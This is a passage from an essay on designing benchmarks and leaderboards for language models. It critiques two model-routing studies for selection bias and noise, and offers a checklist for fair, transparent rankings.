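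These figures are probably too optimistic, because Lee chose the models and scored the table on the same questions. Each combination of kind and language had only 14 questions, so the best of 14 models could easily have come first by luck. About 5% of all answers changed between right and wrong from one run to the next. The lower cost is easier to believe than the 17 extra correct answers.

The two studies also differ on how much the kind of task matters. It accounts for 21 of the 29 questions that Lee could improve, but choosing the best model for each dataset closes only about five of the 24 points in *LLMRouterBench*. The choice of models may be part of the reason, since 20 small models of similar size probably fail in less predictable ways than a mix of strong and weak ones. In both studies, picking a model by the kind of task achieves about as much of the possible improvement as current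 routers do. A leaderboard that ranks models separately for each kind of task already gives readers enough information to choose this way.

Task choice still matters when a router selects the system for each question. The router also has to be tested on a suite, and a different mix of questions could change which router ranks first.

### A checklist for designers

1. State the use that the ranking describes, including time limits and costs.
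2. List the kinds of task involved, and sample several tasks of each kind from more than one source.
3. Publish the weights, the scoring rule and the list of systems before the runs.
4. Give all systems the same resources and the same chance to prepare.
5. Vary the seeds, prompts or settings that users would vary, and repeat the runs.
6. Publish the full score table, with the source of every task.
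7. Report the ranking without each task and without each kind of task.
8. Report who wins under other reasonable weights, and call close results ties.
9. If a smaller suite replaces the full one, check it against the full suite now and then, and against tasks from outside it.
10. Number the versions, and keep some tasks in common when replacing others.
11. Give separate rankings for uses that need different systems.

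Several decisions remain subjective even if a designer follows every step. Someone has to decide which use to rank systems for, where one kind of task ends and the next begins, and how much a failure in one kind should count against a success in another. They also have to decide what range of weights is reasonable and how small a lead is too small to mention. Data on what people use the systems for can inform the weights, but the most frequent uses aren't always the most important. A hospital may have a model draft a hundred letters for every question staff ask it about drug doses and still care more about the doses. These decisions are best made by people who will use the ranking and have no system in it.
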